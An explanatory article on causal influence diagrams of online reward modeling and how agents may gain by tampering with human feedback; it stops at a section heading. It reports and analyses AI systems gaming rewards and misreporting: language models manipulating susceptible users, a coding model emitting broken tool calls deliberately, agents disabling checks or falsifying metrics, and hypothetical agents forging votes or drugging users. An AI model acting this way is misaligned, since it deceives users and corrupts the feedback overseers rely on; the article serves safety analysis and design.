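# Influence diagrams of online reward modeling and the incentive to tamper with feedback

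## Learning a reward from feedback, and how influence diagrams are read

Online reward modeling trains an AI agent on human feedback while the agent is at work. People rate, compare or correct its behavior, and a reward model, which is a function fitted to their feedback, scores each situation. The agent acts to raise that score while new feedback keeps arriving. Because the agent acts among the people who judge it, it can also affect their judgments. Influence diagrams are graphs that show what an agent can affect, what it knows when it acts and what determines its reward. AI safety researchers use them to check whether an agent could get more reward by corrupting the feedback.

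Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users in settings that resembled practical use. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users for better feedback. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible to these tactics, the models learned to identify those users and behave properly with the rest, so a reviewer who sampled a few conversations could easily have missed the problem.

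### The reward and the feedback behind it

The diagrams use terms from reinforcement learning. The *state* is the condition of the world at one time step. The agent takes an *action*, and the next state follows with probabilities that depend on the current state and that action. Each state yields a numerical *reward*. An *episode* is one run from the first state to the last. A *policy* is a rule that uses the information the agent has at the time to give its action, or the probability of each action. The best policy has the highest expected sum of rewards over the episode. This setup is called a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, the probabilities of the next state don't depend on earlier history.

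Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use a toy example. An agent on a small grid pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. Its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. With adjustable weights the formula reads

R = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area),

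where the weights are +1 and −1. Such a set of weights is a *reward parameter*, and two of them matter. One sits in the reward program and produces the *observed reward*, the number the agent receives. The other is the *intended reward parameter*, written Θ*, which stands for what the human wants. No instrument reads Θ* directly.

Few tasks outside games come with a formula like this, and handwritten formulas often reward the wrong thing. Developers can instead learn the reward from *feedback data* (D), such as ratings, demonstrations, corrections, or comparisons between two stretches of behavior. They fit a reward model to D, and the agent treats the model's output as its reward. For comparisons, a common rule is to pick the reward parameter that accounts for as many of the person's choices as possible.

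Feedback gathered during training covers what the agent is actually doing, which helps to prevent degenerate solutions, as Everitt and colleagues note. Developers could instead gather all the feedback first, fit the reward model once and then train the agent against it, but a fitted model is reliable mainly near the behavior that people have judged. An agent searching for high scores moves away from that behavior and may well end up where the model is wrong, and nobody corrects the error once the model is frozen.

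In one commercial example, the developers of the coding tool Cursor served versions of their coding model, Composer, to users, converted the users' reactions into reward and shipped an improved version as often as every five hours (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*). The training pipeline discarded any example with an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command), so on tasks it was likely to fail, Composer learned to emit a broken call deliberately to avoid the negative reward. The developers, who write that each attempt of this kind "essentially becomes a bug report", responded by counting broken calls as failures.

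This is a good argument for online feedback, but it only covers exploits that leave users able to complain and don't block their complaints. An agent that manipulates the users' judgment, or the record of it, may receive approval for behavior they would otherwise have reported as a bug. Correction and corruption both depend on the causal link from the agent's behavior to the feedback, so a designer who removes that link to prevent corruption may also prevent correction.

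### Gaming a reward and tampering with it

Writers on AI safety often use *reward hacking* to mean any unintended route to high reward. The term is too broad for drawing influence diagrams, because these routes run through different variables.

An agent that games a badly specified reward does not interfere with the reward process. Suppose the program in the grid world gave a reward each time a diamond entered the goal area, instead of counting the diamonds there. An agent could then keep earning reward by pushing one diamond in and out for the rest of the episode, and the program would still run exactly as written. Jackson and colleagues give a practical example in which models split code into artificially small functions to do well on a complexity metric.

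Tampering interferes with the process that produces the reward. An agent can tamper by editing the reward function. In a variant of the grid world, two tiles hold the reward weights, and a weight flips between +1 and −1 when the agent stands on its tile. The agent gets the most reward by flipping the rock weight to +1 and then filling the goal area with both rocks and diamonds. An agent can also leave the function unchanged and falsify what goes into it, which Everitt and colleagues call tampering with the reward function's input. For example, if a camera counted the diamonds, the agent could raise the count by holding a photograph of diamonds in front of the lens.

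Both forms of tampering have now been observed, at least in software. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cites earlier findings that agents disabled assertions (checks written into the code), leaked labels or falsified intermediate metrics. Disabling a check is close to editing the reward function, and a falsified metric is a false input.

In *feedback tampering*, the agent manipulates the data used to train the reward model. In one of Everitt and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a robot that collects rocks more easily than diamonds asks its user a question phrased so that the user will almost certainly answer "rocks". In another, the user trains the reward model by pressing a button on the robot's head, and the robot finds that it can press the button by banging its head against a wall. In both cases, the reward model's code is intact and its information about the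 world may be accurate, but it has learned the wrong reward from data that the agent helped to produce.

Everitt and Hutter's first version of the paper (2019) treated feedback tampering as its own class, alongside tampering with the reward function and tampering with its inputs. The 2021 version keeps only the last two classes and counts feedback tampering as a form of tampering with the reward function, on the grounds that corrupt feedback and edited code both leave the agent with a function its user did not intend. Later work tends to use these two classes. For example, *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) adopts them and lists reward gaming separately. The older division is more useful for diagrams of reward learning, where feedback has its own nodes and the arrows into them need to be examined separately.

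It is not always clear whether a real case involves a badly specified reward or a model influencing its feedback. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released a GPT-4o update on April 25, 2025 that made the model noticeably more eager to please, and began to roll it back three days later. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together caused the problem, and that user feedback, which sometimes favors agreeable answers, had probably amplified it. If users simply liked agreement and the signal rewarded it, the reward was badly specified. If flattery changed how users judged the answers, the model was influencing its own feedback. The published account fits either explanation, but the first calls for a better choice of signal and the second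 for some protection of the rater's judgment.

### The parts of a diagram

Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, where Howard and Matheson described them in 1984. A *causal influence diagram* combines them with Judea Pearl's causal graphs, so its arrows represent cause and effect, not just correlation. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists reward tampering among the safety problems that researchers have modeled with more recent variants of these diagrams, along with deception and the political polarization of a recommender system's users.

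An influence diagram has three kinds of node. *Chance nodes*, drawn as circles, are variables determined by the environment. *Decision nodes*, drawn as squares, are the agent's choices. *Utility nodes*, drawn as diamonds, are the numbers whose expected sum the agent maximizes. A solid arrow into a chance or utility node means that the variable at the arrow's tail may causally affect the one at its head. An arrow into a decision node, usually drawn dotted, is an *information link*, which means that the agent knows the value of the variable at the tail when it makes the decision. The arrows may not form a loop.

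The diagram specifies only this structure. To make it a quantitative model, an analyst gives every chance and utility node a probability distribution conditional on its *parents*, the nodes with arrows into it. The analyst leaves decision nodes to the agent, whose policy for each decision may depend only on that decision's parents.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) starts from an ordinary MDP with three time steps, three states, two actions and three rewards. The following table shows the whole diagram.

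| Node | Kind | Arrows into it |
|---|---|---|
| S₁ | chance | none |
| A₁ | decision | S₁ (information link) |
| S₂ | chance | S₁, A₁ |
| A₂ | decision | S₂ (information link) |
| S₃ | chance | S₂, A₂ |
| R₁, R₂, R₃ | utility | S₁, S₂ and S₃ respectively |

The missing arrows express the diagram's strongest assumptions. There is no arrow from S₁ to S₃, which is the Markov property, and actions affect rewards only through states. The diagram also has no node for the reward function or for feedback, so it cannot represent tampering with either. Citing it as evidence that an agent will not tamper would therefore assume the conclusion.

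If the agent does not know what earns reward, the diagram needs an added chance node Θᴿ for the unknown reward parameter. This node has an arrow to each of the three rewards but no information link to either action, because the agent does not observe it. Past rewards are now evidence about Θᴿ, so the second action also needs information links from the earlier state, action and rewards. Some definitions of influence diagrams forbid arrows out of utility nodes, which would rule out a link from R₁ to A₂, but diagrams that model MDPs in this way drop that restriction. The full diagram of reward modeling also adds nodes for the feedback itself.

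### Reading the paths

An analyst first lists every *directed path* from a decision to a utility, which is a route that follows the arrows forward. In the three-step MDP, the second action has one such path, A₂ → S₃ → R₃, and the first action has three. The analyst then marks the variables along each path, since the action can change the reward only through them. R₁ is on no path because it depends on a state that precedes both actions.

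The next job is to sort the marked variables by what lies between them and the reward.

| Path from A₁ | Between the variable and the reward | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ → S₂ → R₂ | nothing | control of S₂ |
| A₁ → S₂ → S₃ → R₃ | no action of the agent | control of S₂ and S₃ |
| A₁ → S₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃ | A₂, for the variable S₂ | S₂ as information for A₂ |

If a path leads from a variable to the reward without passing through a later action of the same agent, the agent may gain by pushing the variable to a particular value, which is an incentive for *control*. If every path passes through one of the agent's own later actions, the agent can gain only by making the variable more informative, which improves the later action. This is an incentive for *information*. The agent gains nothing by misleading itself, because the later action serves the same rewards as the earlier one. Where the later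 action serves different rewards, this argument fails and the analyst needs a diagram with several agents. In the table, S₂ has both kinds of path, so an incentive to control it remains possible.

An invented example illustrates the difference. An object covered in mud is equally likely to be a diamond or a rock, and the variable Z records which it is. In its first action, the agent can wipe the object clean, paint it to look like a diamond, or leave it alone. The agent then sees the object's appearance, O, and in its second action either pushes the object into the goal area or leaves it where it is. The agent earns +1 for pushing a diamond into the goal area, −1 for pushing a rock there, and 0 for leaving the object behind.

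The appearance O affects the reward only through the second action. If the agent wipes the object clean, it pushes the diamonds and leaves the rocks, for an expected reward of ½. If it paints the object, every object looks alike and the expected reward is 0 whether it pushes or not, so it gains nothing by painting.

Now suppose the reward program bases the reward on how the object in the goal area looks. This adds an arrow from O to the reward. Wiping still earns ½, since half the objects look like diamonds, but painting and pushing earns 1 every time. The new path from the first action through O to the reward avoids the second action, so the incentive to inform becomes an incentive to deceive. Similarly, how safe feedback is depends largely on whether it affects the reward only by informing the agent's later choices or also through a path that bypasses them.

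The last step is to drop the information links that cannot help the system decide. Only information paths need this check, because control paths contain no such links. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) give the example of a system that recommends a calorie intake from fitness tracker data. The system sees the user's step count and an estimate of walking distance that the tracker derives from the step count alone. The estimate may well be informative about how active the user is, but it adds nothing when the system already has the step count. The link from the estimate to the recommendation is therefore *nonrequisite*, and the analyst can delete it along with every path through it.

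The general test is *d-separation*, a rule for whether one variable can carry information about another when the values of some further variables are already known. Here a path may run against the arrows as well as along them, because effects are evidence about their causes. The analyst looks at each variable in the middle of the path:

- In a chain (X → W → Y) or a fork (X ← W → Y), information passes unless W is known.
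- In a collider (X → W ← Y), where two causes meet in a common effect, information passes only if W, or something downstream of W, is known.

Burglaries and earthquakes are unrelated, but both can set off an alarm, which makes the alarm a collider. Someone who knows that the alarm rang should think a burglary less likely after learning that there was an earthquake.

Two variables are d-separated when every path between them is blocked. To test an information link, the analyst treats the decision and all its other parents as known, then checks whether the linked variable still has an unblocked path to any utility downstream of the decision. If it doesn't, the analyst removes the link.

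In the three-step MDP, whether an information link from S₁ to A₂ is useful depends on whether the agent knows the reward function. If it does, S₁ affects R₃ only through S₂, which the agent already observes, so the link adds nothing. But if the reward function depends on an unknown parameter Θᴿ and the agent observes past rewards, the link becomes useful because observing the collider R₁ opens the path S₁ → R₁ ← Θᴿ → R₃. Intuitively, the agent learns little about what earns reward from a reward of 1 at the first step unless it also remembers the state that earned it.

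### The criterion for a single decision

For diagrams with one decision, researchers have turned the rule about control into a theorem. The definition behind it comes from Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*. Let A be the decision, *c* the information the agent has when it decides, and U the sum of the utilities. Take a variable X and some alternative decision *a*. Write U_{X_a} for the total utility when X has the value it would have had under *a*, while everything else follows from the decision the agent really made. There is an incentive to control X if, for every optimal policy π*, some *c* of positive probability and some alternative *a* satisfy

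E_π*[U_{X_a} | c] ≠ E_π*[U | c].

Their example is a lecturer who cares about test results and decides whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects the results both directly and through attendance. It works partly through attendance if the expected results would change when attendance is set to what it would have been with the lecture online, while the lecture stays offline in every other respect. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe the same test in *Incentives from a causal perspective* using two copies of the decision, one that acts on the world only through a variable X and one that acts in all remaining ways. The incentive applies to X if the first copy affects the utility.

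*Agent Incentives* (2021) calls this an *instrumental control incentive* and gives the graphical criterion. A single-decision diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through X:

A ⇢ X ⇢ U,

where a dashed arrow stands for any number of arrows in a row. "Admits" is a technical word. It means that some choice of probability distributions, consistent with the arrows, produces the incentive. It does not mean that the actual distributions do.

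If no path runs through X, the analyst can therefore rule out the incentive without measuring anything, because no choice of numbers would produce it. A path shows only that the incentive is possible, because an arrow permits an influence without guaranteeing one. Everitt and colleagues mention two cases in which a tampering path exists but tampering does not increase the reward: a reward model that ignores its feedback, and a reward function that already assigns the maximum to every state. The diagram also does not show how strong an incentive is, so a path through which tampering would add a thousandth of a point looks the same as one through which it would double the reward.

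An older criterion, from Everitt and colleagues' 2019 paper *Understanding Agent Incentives*, covers more variables. It identifies those an agent would gain from controlling if it could set them at will. A variable X meets the criterion if a directed path leads from X to a utility after the useless information links are removed, even if the decision cannot reach X. Carey and colleagues objected that this overstates what shapes behavior. Under the older criterion, a chess program always has an incentive to control whether its opponent resigns immediately, though it has no way to do so.

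The objection is sound for predicting behavior when the diagram matches the world, but the older criterion is still useful when the diagram may be wrong. The newer criterion rules out an incentive to control a variable whenever no arrow leads to it from the decision, and designers can easily overlook such an arrow. For example, some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through particular sequences of moves. A diagram drawn by someone unaware of the bug would show the moves affecting the score only through play, so the newer criterion would rule out an incentive to control the memory that holds the score. The older criterion would flag that memory as worth controlling for any agent that found a way to do it, so designers could check for missing arrows there.

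The analysis also idealizes by assuming optimal policies. An incentive in this sense is a property of the decision problem, and a weak system may never find the strategy that a path in the diagram makes available. Everitt and colleagues therefore expect such incentives to matter mainly for systems capable enough to exploit them, though they leave open whether that requires advanced causal reasoning.

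The theorem covers one decision, but an agent that learns from feedback over time makes many. Everitt and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, describe two ways to extend it. The first is to study one decision at a time, holding the policy for every other decision fixed. This is questionable when the other decisions would adapt to the change under study. It also treats a later action as an ordinary link in the causal chain, which blurs the line between control and information. The second is to treat the agent's whole policy as a single decision. This works only for a single agent, and it no longer shows which action an incentive belongs to. For diagrams with several time steps, the reward tampering paper relies instead on the two rules above. The agent gains nothing by influencing a variable that is on no directed path from a decision to a reward. If a variable reaches reward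 only through the agent's own later actions, the agent benefits from influencing it only for information.

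## Drawing online reward modeling and finding the tampering path

A diagram of online reward modeling can start from the three-step MDP and add the variables that produce the reward. The arrows among states and actions stay the same. The intended reward parameter Θ* becomes a chance node with no arrows into it, because nothing in the episode determines what the human wants. Like the unknown parameter Θᴿ, it has no information link to any action. Each time step also gets a chance node Dᵢ for the human's feedback at that step. Θ* has an arrow to every Dᵢ, since people rate and correct behavior according to what they want. Each reward Rᵢ has arrows from the state that the reward model scores and from the feedback that has trained the model by then.

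No arrow runs directly from Θ* to the rewards. What the human wants affects the rewards only through the feedback, so an agent that controlled all the feedback would control all of that influence. Schemes in which the reward depends directly on Θ* need a different diagram and create different incentives.

The analyst still has to decide what else affects the feedback and how soon the feedback affects the reward. Two diagrams from 2019 differ on both points. In 2018, Everitt and Hutter used causal graphs without decision and utility nodes. According to *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I*, they therefore had to supplement the graphs with formal theorems about incentives that an analyst can read directly from an influence diagram.

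### Two drawings from 2019

In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt and colleagues let feedback depend on the whole trajectory, which means every state and action so far:

Dᵢ = G(S₁, A₁, …, Sᵢ, Aᵢ; Θ*)

Rᵢ = M(Sᵢ | D₁, …, Dᵢ₋₁)

G is the process by which the human produces feedback. M is the reward model, and the items after the bar are the feedback it was trained on. The reward uses earlier feedback only, so R₁ comes from the model as it was before any feedback arrived.

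In the 2019 version of the reward tampering paper, Everitt and Hutter let feedback depend on the current state alone, and it affects the reward in the same step:

Dᵢ ~ P(· | Θ*, Sᵢ)

Θᵢ = RM(D₁, …, Dᵢ)

Rᵢ = R(Sᵢ; Θᵢ)

The sign ~ means the feedback is a random draw, so the same person may respond differently to the same situation. RM is the rule that fits a reward parameter Θᵢ to all the feedback so far. Θᵢ is an estimate of Θ*, and the agent's reward depends on the estimate.

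The following table lists the arrows into each feedback and reward node. "Trajectory drawing" refers to the first pair of equations and "state drawing" to the second set.

| Node | Arrows into it, trajectory drawing | Arrows into it, state drawing |
|---|---|---|
| D₁ | Θ*, S₁, A₁ | Θ*, S₁ |
| D₂ | Θ*, S₁, A₁, S₂, A₂ | Θ*, S₂ |
| D₃ | omitted, as it would affect only R₄ | Θ*, S₃ |
| R₁ | S₁ | S₁, D₁ |
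| R₂ | S₂, D₁ | S₂, D₁, D₂ |
| R₃ | S₃, D₁, D₂ | S₃, D₁, D₂, D₃ |

### Tracing the tampering path

A tampering path leads from an action through feedback to a reward without passing a later action of the same agent. In the trajectory drawing, the shortest one is

A₁ → D₁ → R₂.

The agent acts, the human responds to the action, and the updated model scores the next state. In the state drawing, the shortest is

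A₁ → S₂ → D₂ → R₂.

Here the action changes the state, the new state affects the feedback, and the feedback changes how the model scores that same state.

Both paths reach the reward at the second step. In the trajectory drawing, the feedback comes in the same step as the action, one step before the reward. In the state drawing, it comes one step after the action, in the same step as the reward. The agent can therefore influence every piece of feedback in the trajectory drawing, but not the first piece in the state drawing, where D₁ depends on a state that precedes both actions.

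These are all the tampering paths from the first action:

| Reward | Trajectory drawing | State drawing |
|---|---|---|
| R₂ | A₁ → D₁ → R₂ | A₁ → S₂ → D₂ → R₂ |
| R₃ | A₁ → D₁ → R₃; A₁ → D₂ → R₃; A₁ → S₂ → D₂ → R₃ | A₁ → S₂ → D₂ → R₃; A₁ → S₂ → S₃ → D₃ → R₃ |

The second action has one tampering path in each drawing, A₂ → D₂ → R₃ in one and A₂ → S₃ → D₃ → R₃ in the other. An agent one step from the end of the episode may therefore still gain by tampering. The shortest path makes it easy to show that an incentive is possible, but the gain may come through a longer one. If the agent spends a whole step tampering and does nothing useful in it, R₂ may be zero and the gain appears only in R₃.

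Everitt and Hutter illustrate the state drawing with another variant of the grid world. Before each episode, the human's weights for diamonds and for rocks are set at random to +1 or −1. The agent can ask an expert, who reports both weights correctly, or a fool, who always reports +1 for both. The fitting rule treats either report as accurate. The agent's move to the fool's tile corresponds to the arrow from action to state, and the fool's report corresponds to the arrow from state to feedback. The report changes the fitted weights, which in turn change the reward. The agent usually gets more reward by asking the fool and then collecting both diamonds and rocks.

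Feedback also has a legitimate use in these diagrams. In the state drawing, the agent sees the feedback received so far, so there is a path A₁ → S₂ → D₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃. This is an information path because it passes through the agent's second action. The agent may visit the expert to find out what is worth collecting. But D₂ also lies on a tampering path, so the incentive to control it remains.

The choice of drawing affects what the analyst must put into the state. If people give feedback by comparing two video clips of earlier behavior, the trajectory drawing already covers this, because feedback can depend on any past state or action. In the state drawing, the current state must include the clips and the condition of the person giving feedback. An analyst who includes only the positions of the agent, the rocks and the diamonds leaves out, perhaps without noticing, any tampering that works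 by changing the person.

### The claim and its exception

Everitt and Hutter conclude from the state drawing that standard reward-modeling agents *may* have a feedback tampering incentive. A standard agent maximizes the rewards it will actually receive, as scored by the reward model as it stands by then. "May" means the same as "admits" in the single-decision criterion, so the claim is about the diagram's structure, and the size of any gain has to be calculated separately.

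The definition of a tampering incentive adds to the rule about control the condition that the agent must gain by changing the variable's value rather than preserving it. The diagram's arrows don't show which of these benefits the agent, so the analyst has to argue that changing the value does, based on what the agent would want the feedback to be.

The exception is a reward model that ignores its feedback, so that RM returns the same parameter whatever the human says. Such a model can't learn from honest feedback either. A model that limits the influence of each rating is more useful. If it averages 1,000 ratings, one forged rating can shift the average by at most a thousandth of the rating scale, which reduces the gain from forging a rating without changing the diagram.

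A frozen reward model belongs to a different case. It has learned from feedback, but people gave all of it before the agent acted, so no arrow leads from the agent's actions to the feedback. The agent can still exploit the model's errors. Two recent papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) draw this problem. In the graph in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), a prompt and its response carry some features that bear on the true reward and others that don't, such as length or style. Both kinds affect the predicted reward, and the arrow from the irrelevant features to the prediction is what permits reward hacking. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has a similar chain, from the response through surface features such as bullet points and a confident tone to the model's estimate. (Its D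 stands for the response, not the feedback.)

Neither graph contains feedback that the response could change, so both describe the gaming of a fitted reward model. This is appropriate while the reward model stays frozen. The remedies these papers propose target the step from features to predicted reward, either by filtering out irrelevant features or by correcting for them statistically. If developers keep collecting ratings from people who have read the responses, the graph must include an arrow from response to feedback, which these remedies do not remove.

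### Where the reward model sits

Everitt and colleagues give two tests for an accurate diagram. First, it should have a directed path from X to Y if and only if an outside change to X could affect Y. Second, if two variables are statistically dependent given a set of other variables, they should not be d-separated given that set. Several diagrams of the same system can pass both tests, because the analyst can split a variable into parts, merge several into one, or leave some out.

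The first such choice is whether the reward model belongs to the agent. Everitt and Hutter count it as part of the agent in their main drawing, which is why the agent has access to the feedback. An appendix redraws the scheme from the point of view of the component that chooses actions. The fitted parameter is now a node in that component's environment, and the shortest path becomes

A₁ → S₂ → D₂ → Θ₂ → R₂.

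The incentive to tamper with feedback is the same whether the reward model is drawn inside or outside the agent. The boundary matters more for attacks on the reward model. If the model is inside the agent and the analyst treats it as a fixed rule, the diagram has no reward model variable that the agent could edit. If Θ₂ is outside, the analyst can ask whether the agent can write to the file that holds the parameter, and add an arrow S₂ → Θ₂ if it can.

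Whether an incentive exists can depend on where the analyst draws the boundary. Everitt and Hutter discuss agents that plan with a learned model of the world and sometimes choose plans that score well only because the model is wrong. They argue that the planner and the model together have no incentive to corrupt their own beliefs. The planner alone, with the model as part of its environment, may well have an incentive to exploit or tamper with the model. An analyst should therefore specify which component makes the decisions before reading any paths.

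The second choice is whether to give the fitted parameter Θᵢ its own node. Because the feedback fully determines Θᵢ, the analyst can omit the node and draw arrows straight from feedback to reward, which is called *marginalizing out* a variable in probability theory. Every path through the omitted node remains in a shorter form. Both main drawings from 2019 omit the node, but this again leaves nowhere to draw an arrow for changing the parameter directly rather than through the feedback.

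### Why the intended reward parameter stays

An analyst can't drop Θ* in the same way, even though the agent never observes it and no action affects it. Suppose the human wants either diamonds or rocks, with equal probability, and answers honestly at two successive steps. Even someone who knows both states can then use the first answer to predict the second perfectly. In the diagram, this dependence comes from the fork D₁ ← Θ* → D₂. If the analyst deletes Θ* from the state drawing, the known states block every remaining path between the two answers, and the diagram wrongly implies that the answers are independent given the states.

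An arrow from D₁ to D₂ would restore the correlation but misstate the causes. It would imply that an agent could change what the human says next by forging the first answer. Everitt and colleagues point out that the two answers are correlated because both reflect what the human wants, not because the first influences the second.

Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, give a simpler illustration of why a good statistical fit is not enough. They draw one graph in which rain makes a pavement slippery and another with some of the arrows reversed, so that the slippery pavement causes the rain. Both graphs impose the same independence constraints on the data, so either can be used to predict one variable from another. But working out what happens when an agent interferes with a variable requires the causally correct graph.

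### Which situations the feedback covers

The arrow from state to feedback in the state drawing combines two effects. The state affects what the feedback is about, because people more often comment on what an agent is doing than on situations it is unlikely to face. It also affects how trustworthy the feedback is, because the state includes the effects of anything the agent has done to the person or the channel.

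Developers can weaken the first effect by asking about hypothetical situations. Everitt and Hutter note that richer feedback, such as comparisons and demonstrations, is easier to separate from the current state than a single reward number per step. They consider this separation essential for avoiding some kinds of reward corruption. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives formal support. It shows that without simplifying assumptions, no agent can avoid the problem of corrupt rewards, essentially because the agent doesn't know how the reward it observes relates to the true one. Agents can avoid the problem when the data allow enough cross-checking between sources.

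In some methods, the agent does not affect what the feedback covers. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes a teacher who selects environments and feedback based on how much they reveal about the reward. In its model of the human, the probability of a choice depends on the reward weights, the person's rationality and the available options. If this model were drawn as an influence diagram of an acting agent, it would have no arrow from the agent's behavior to the feedback, and so no tampering path.

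Whether that is accurate depends on the second effect. The agent may have flattered, misled or drugged the person who answers questions about hypothetical situations. Hypothetical questions prevent the agent from choosing the subject, but they protect the answers only if the agent can't affect the person who gives them or the record of what they said. *REALab* (2020), which describes a test environment for tampering, holds that any feedback mechanism will be open to influence. It acknowledges that most reinforcement learning experiments of the time did not allow such influence, but expects it to become normal in important applications, especially for tasks that need human feedback.

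### When the feedback arrives

Both drawings from 2019 retrain the reward model at every step. Real systems often wait and retrain on a batch. To draw this, let u(i) be the last step whose feedback has entered the reward model when it computes Rᵢ. The reward is then

Rᵢ = R(Sᵢ; RM(D₁, …, D_u(i))).

In the state drawing, u(i) = i, and in the trajectory drawing, u(i) = i − 1. If developers freeze the model before the agent starts, u(i) = 0 and the model never uses the agent's feedback. If they update the model in batches, u(i) stays constant between updates and jumps at each one.

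A tampering path exists only if the agent can influence feedback that updates the reward model before a later reward the agent is maximizing. If developers retrain the model only between episodes, feedback from one episode affects only the rewards of later episodes. An agent that maximizes only its current episode's reward then has no tampering path, because those later rewards are not among its utility nodes. The path returns if developers retrain the model during an episode or if the agent's objective covers several episodes.

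Batching does not give this protection when the ratings themselves are the reward. The language models in Williams and Carroll's experiments learned from the reactions of the users they were talking to, so manipulating a user could increase a model's reward without a reward model having to be retrained first.

*SDVDiag* (2026) describes a system that diagnoses faults in the software functions of connected vehicles and collects feedback continuously. It gathers the feedback in the background and stores it so that it survives restarts. Experts see two candidates and say which is more likely to be a cause of a given event. Their answers train a reward model, which supplies the training signal for the system's policies. One of these policies proposes causal links and, when the system generates questions for the experts, identifies the links it is least certain about. Its output therefore affects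 which questions the experts answer, so a diagram of the system needs an arrow from the policy's decisions to the feedback. With that arrow, an analyst can't use the structure alone to rule out an incentive to tamper with the feedback. The arrow doesn't show that the policy manipulates anyone, and selecting uncertain cases is a sensible way to save the experts' time.

### The 2021 version

The 2021 version of the reward tampering paper removes feedback from the main diagram. Everitt and colleagues instead use a reward parameter that can change from one step to the next:

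Θᵢ₊₁ ~ P(· | Θᵢ, Θ*, Sᵢ, Aᵢ)

Rᵢ = R(Sᵢ; Θᵢ)

Rᵢ* = R(Sᵢ; Θ*)

Θᵢ is the parameter the system is using at step i, Rᵢ is the reward the agent observes, and Rᵢ* is the reward it would get if the parameter were right. The first line covers every way in which the parameter can change, whether through the user's corrections or the agent's interference. The shortest tampering path is now

A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂.

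The example is the grid world in which two parameter tiles hold the reward weights. The weights now start out favoring rocks by mistake, and the user corrects them if the agent visits the user's tile. The paper adds a set of *intended conditions*, formally a subset of all state-action pairs. In this example, the agent must not walk around the user or step on the parameter tiles. A standard agent can get more reward by breaking either condition.

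This version is more general because the same diagram covers forged feedback, edited code and avoidance of the user. An analyst who doesn't yet know how an agent might tamper can still represent the possibility. An ordinary MDP doesn't specify which part of the environment is the reward function or which ways of changing it are legitimate. Someone has to specify both before "tampering" has a definite meaning, and the intended conditions do so explicitly, whereas the earlier drawings left this to the reader.

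The more general diagram shows less detail. A user's correction and an agent's forgery both change Θ₂, and the diagram has no feedback node where an analyst could tell them apart. Only the intended conditions distinguish them, and the arrows don't show those conditions. With the 2019 diagrams, a designer can ask whether the agent influences the subject of the feedback, the person who gives it or the record of it, and can look for a safeguard at that point. The 2021 paper restores the nodes Dᵢ when it discusses agents that learn Θ* directly from what the user provides, because the question there is what the agent would do to the data.

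The new equation also assumes that the current parameter summarizes all earlier feedback. This may fail if developers refit the model to the full set of feedback each time. Two sets of comparisons can produce the same fitted parameter, yet adding the same new comparison to each can change the parameter by different amounts, for example if one set contains ten comparisons and the other ten thousand. To model such a system accurately, the analyst would have to include the stored feedback in Θᵢ or in the state.

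### Sorting cases by the arrow they use

Everitt and Hutter list several cases of feedback tampering, all hypothetical except one about a social network, which they label "possibly real". The cases differ in which part of the route to the feedback the agent exploits.

| Case | Route to the feedback | What happens to the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| A city's AI submits votes to itself | action → record | false votes swamp real ones |
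| A robot asks a suggestive question | action → answer | the answer is predictable in advance |
| A social network wears down its users' judgment | action → person → ratings | users come to like what it serves |
| An agent gives its user a drug that makes people approve of anything | action → person → ratings | approval no longer depends on behavior |
| An agent plants news stories about how to train a reward model | action → person → choice of feedback | the user gives feedback the agent prefers |

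In the first case, a city learns its residents' preferences through a web interface, and the AI that runs the city's services discovers that it can submit as many preferences as it likes. It soon approves everything it does, including submitting these approvals. The residents are unaffected and still vote honestly, so a designer can address the problem by checking who submits each vote. That check would not help with the suggestive question, because a real user answers it. The agent has chosen a question whose answer hardly depends on Θ*, so the designer would have to restrict what the agent may ask or make the reward model discount the answer.

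Tampering that changes the person has longer-lasting effects. In the state drawing, it follows the path A₁ → S₂ → S₃ → D₃ → R₃. The change to the person persists from one state to the next and affects all later feedback. Secure records and neutral questions don't help, because the person sincerely reports a judgment that the agent has altered.

An agent can also tamper by preventing feedback. Everitt and Hutter mention an agent that stops its user from giving feedback while it keeps exploiting a faulty reward function. Composer's deliberately broken tool calls had a similar effect. The diagram needs no new arrow for this kind of tampering, since "no feedback" is one of the values Dᵢ can take.

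For the social network, the diagram depends on a debatable assumption. Neither 2019 drawing has an arrow into Θ*, so what the human wants can't change during the episode. A user who has become easier to please therefore counts as having the same wants but now giving misleading feedback. One could object that the user's tastes have really changed and that the feedback reports them correctly. *REALab* comes closer to that description with its example of a personal assistant that should conform to the user's current preferences but has an incentive to influence them, so that the user later approves of behavior they would not have endorsed at first. To draw it this way, the analyst would replace Θ* with a separate node for each time step, add arrows from the states into those nodes, and decide whether the agent should serve the user's preferences from before or after the influence.

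## Calculating when feedback tampering pays

A tampering path shows only that tampering would be profitable under some set of probabilities. The proof of the single-decision criterion in *Agent Incentives* constructs such a set. Every variable on the path copies the one before it and everything else is 0, so the agent's choice of 0 or 1 becomes its utility. Few real systems look like this, so the analyst has to put realistic numbers on the nodes and compare the agent's expected utility when it tampers and when it works honestly.

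### The expert and the fool

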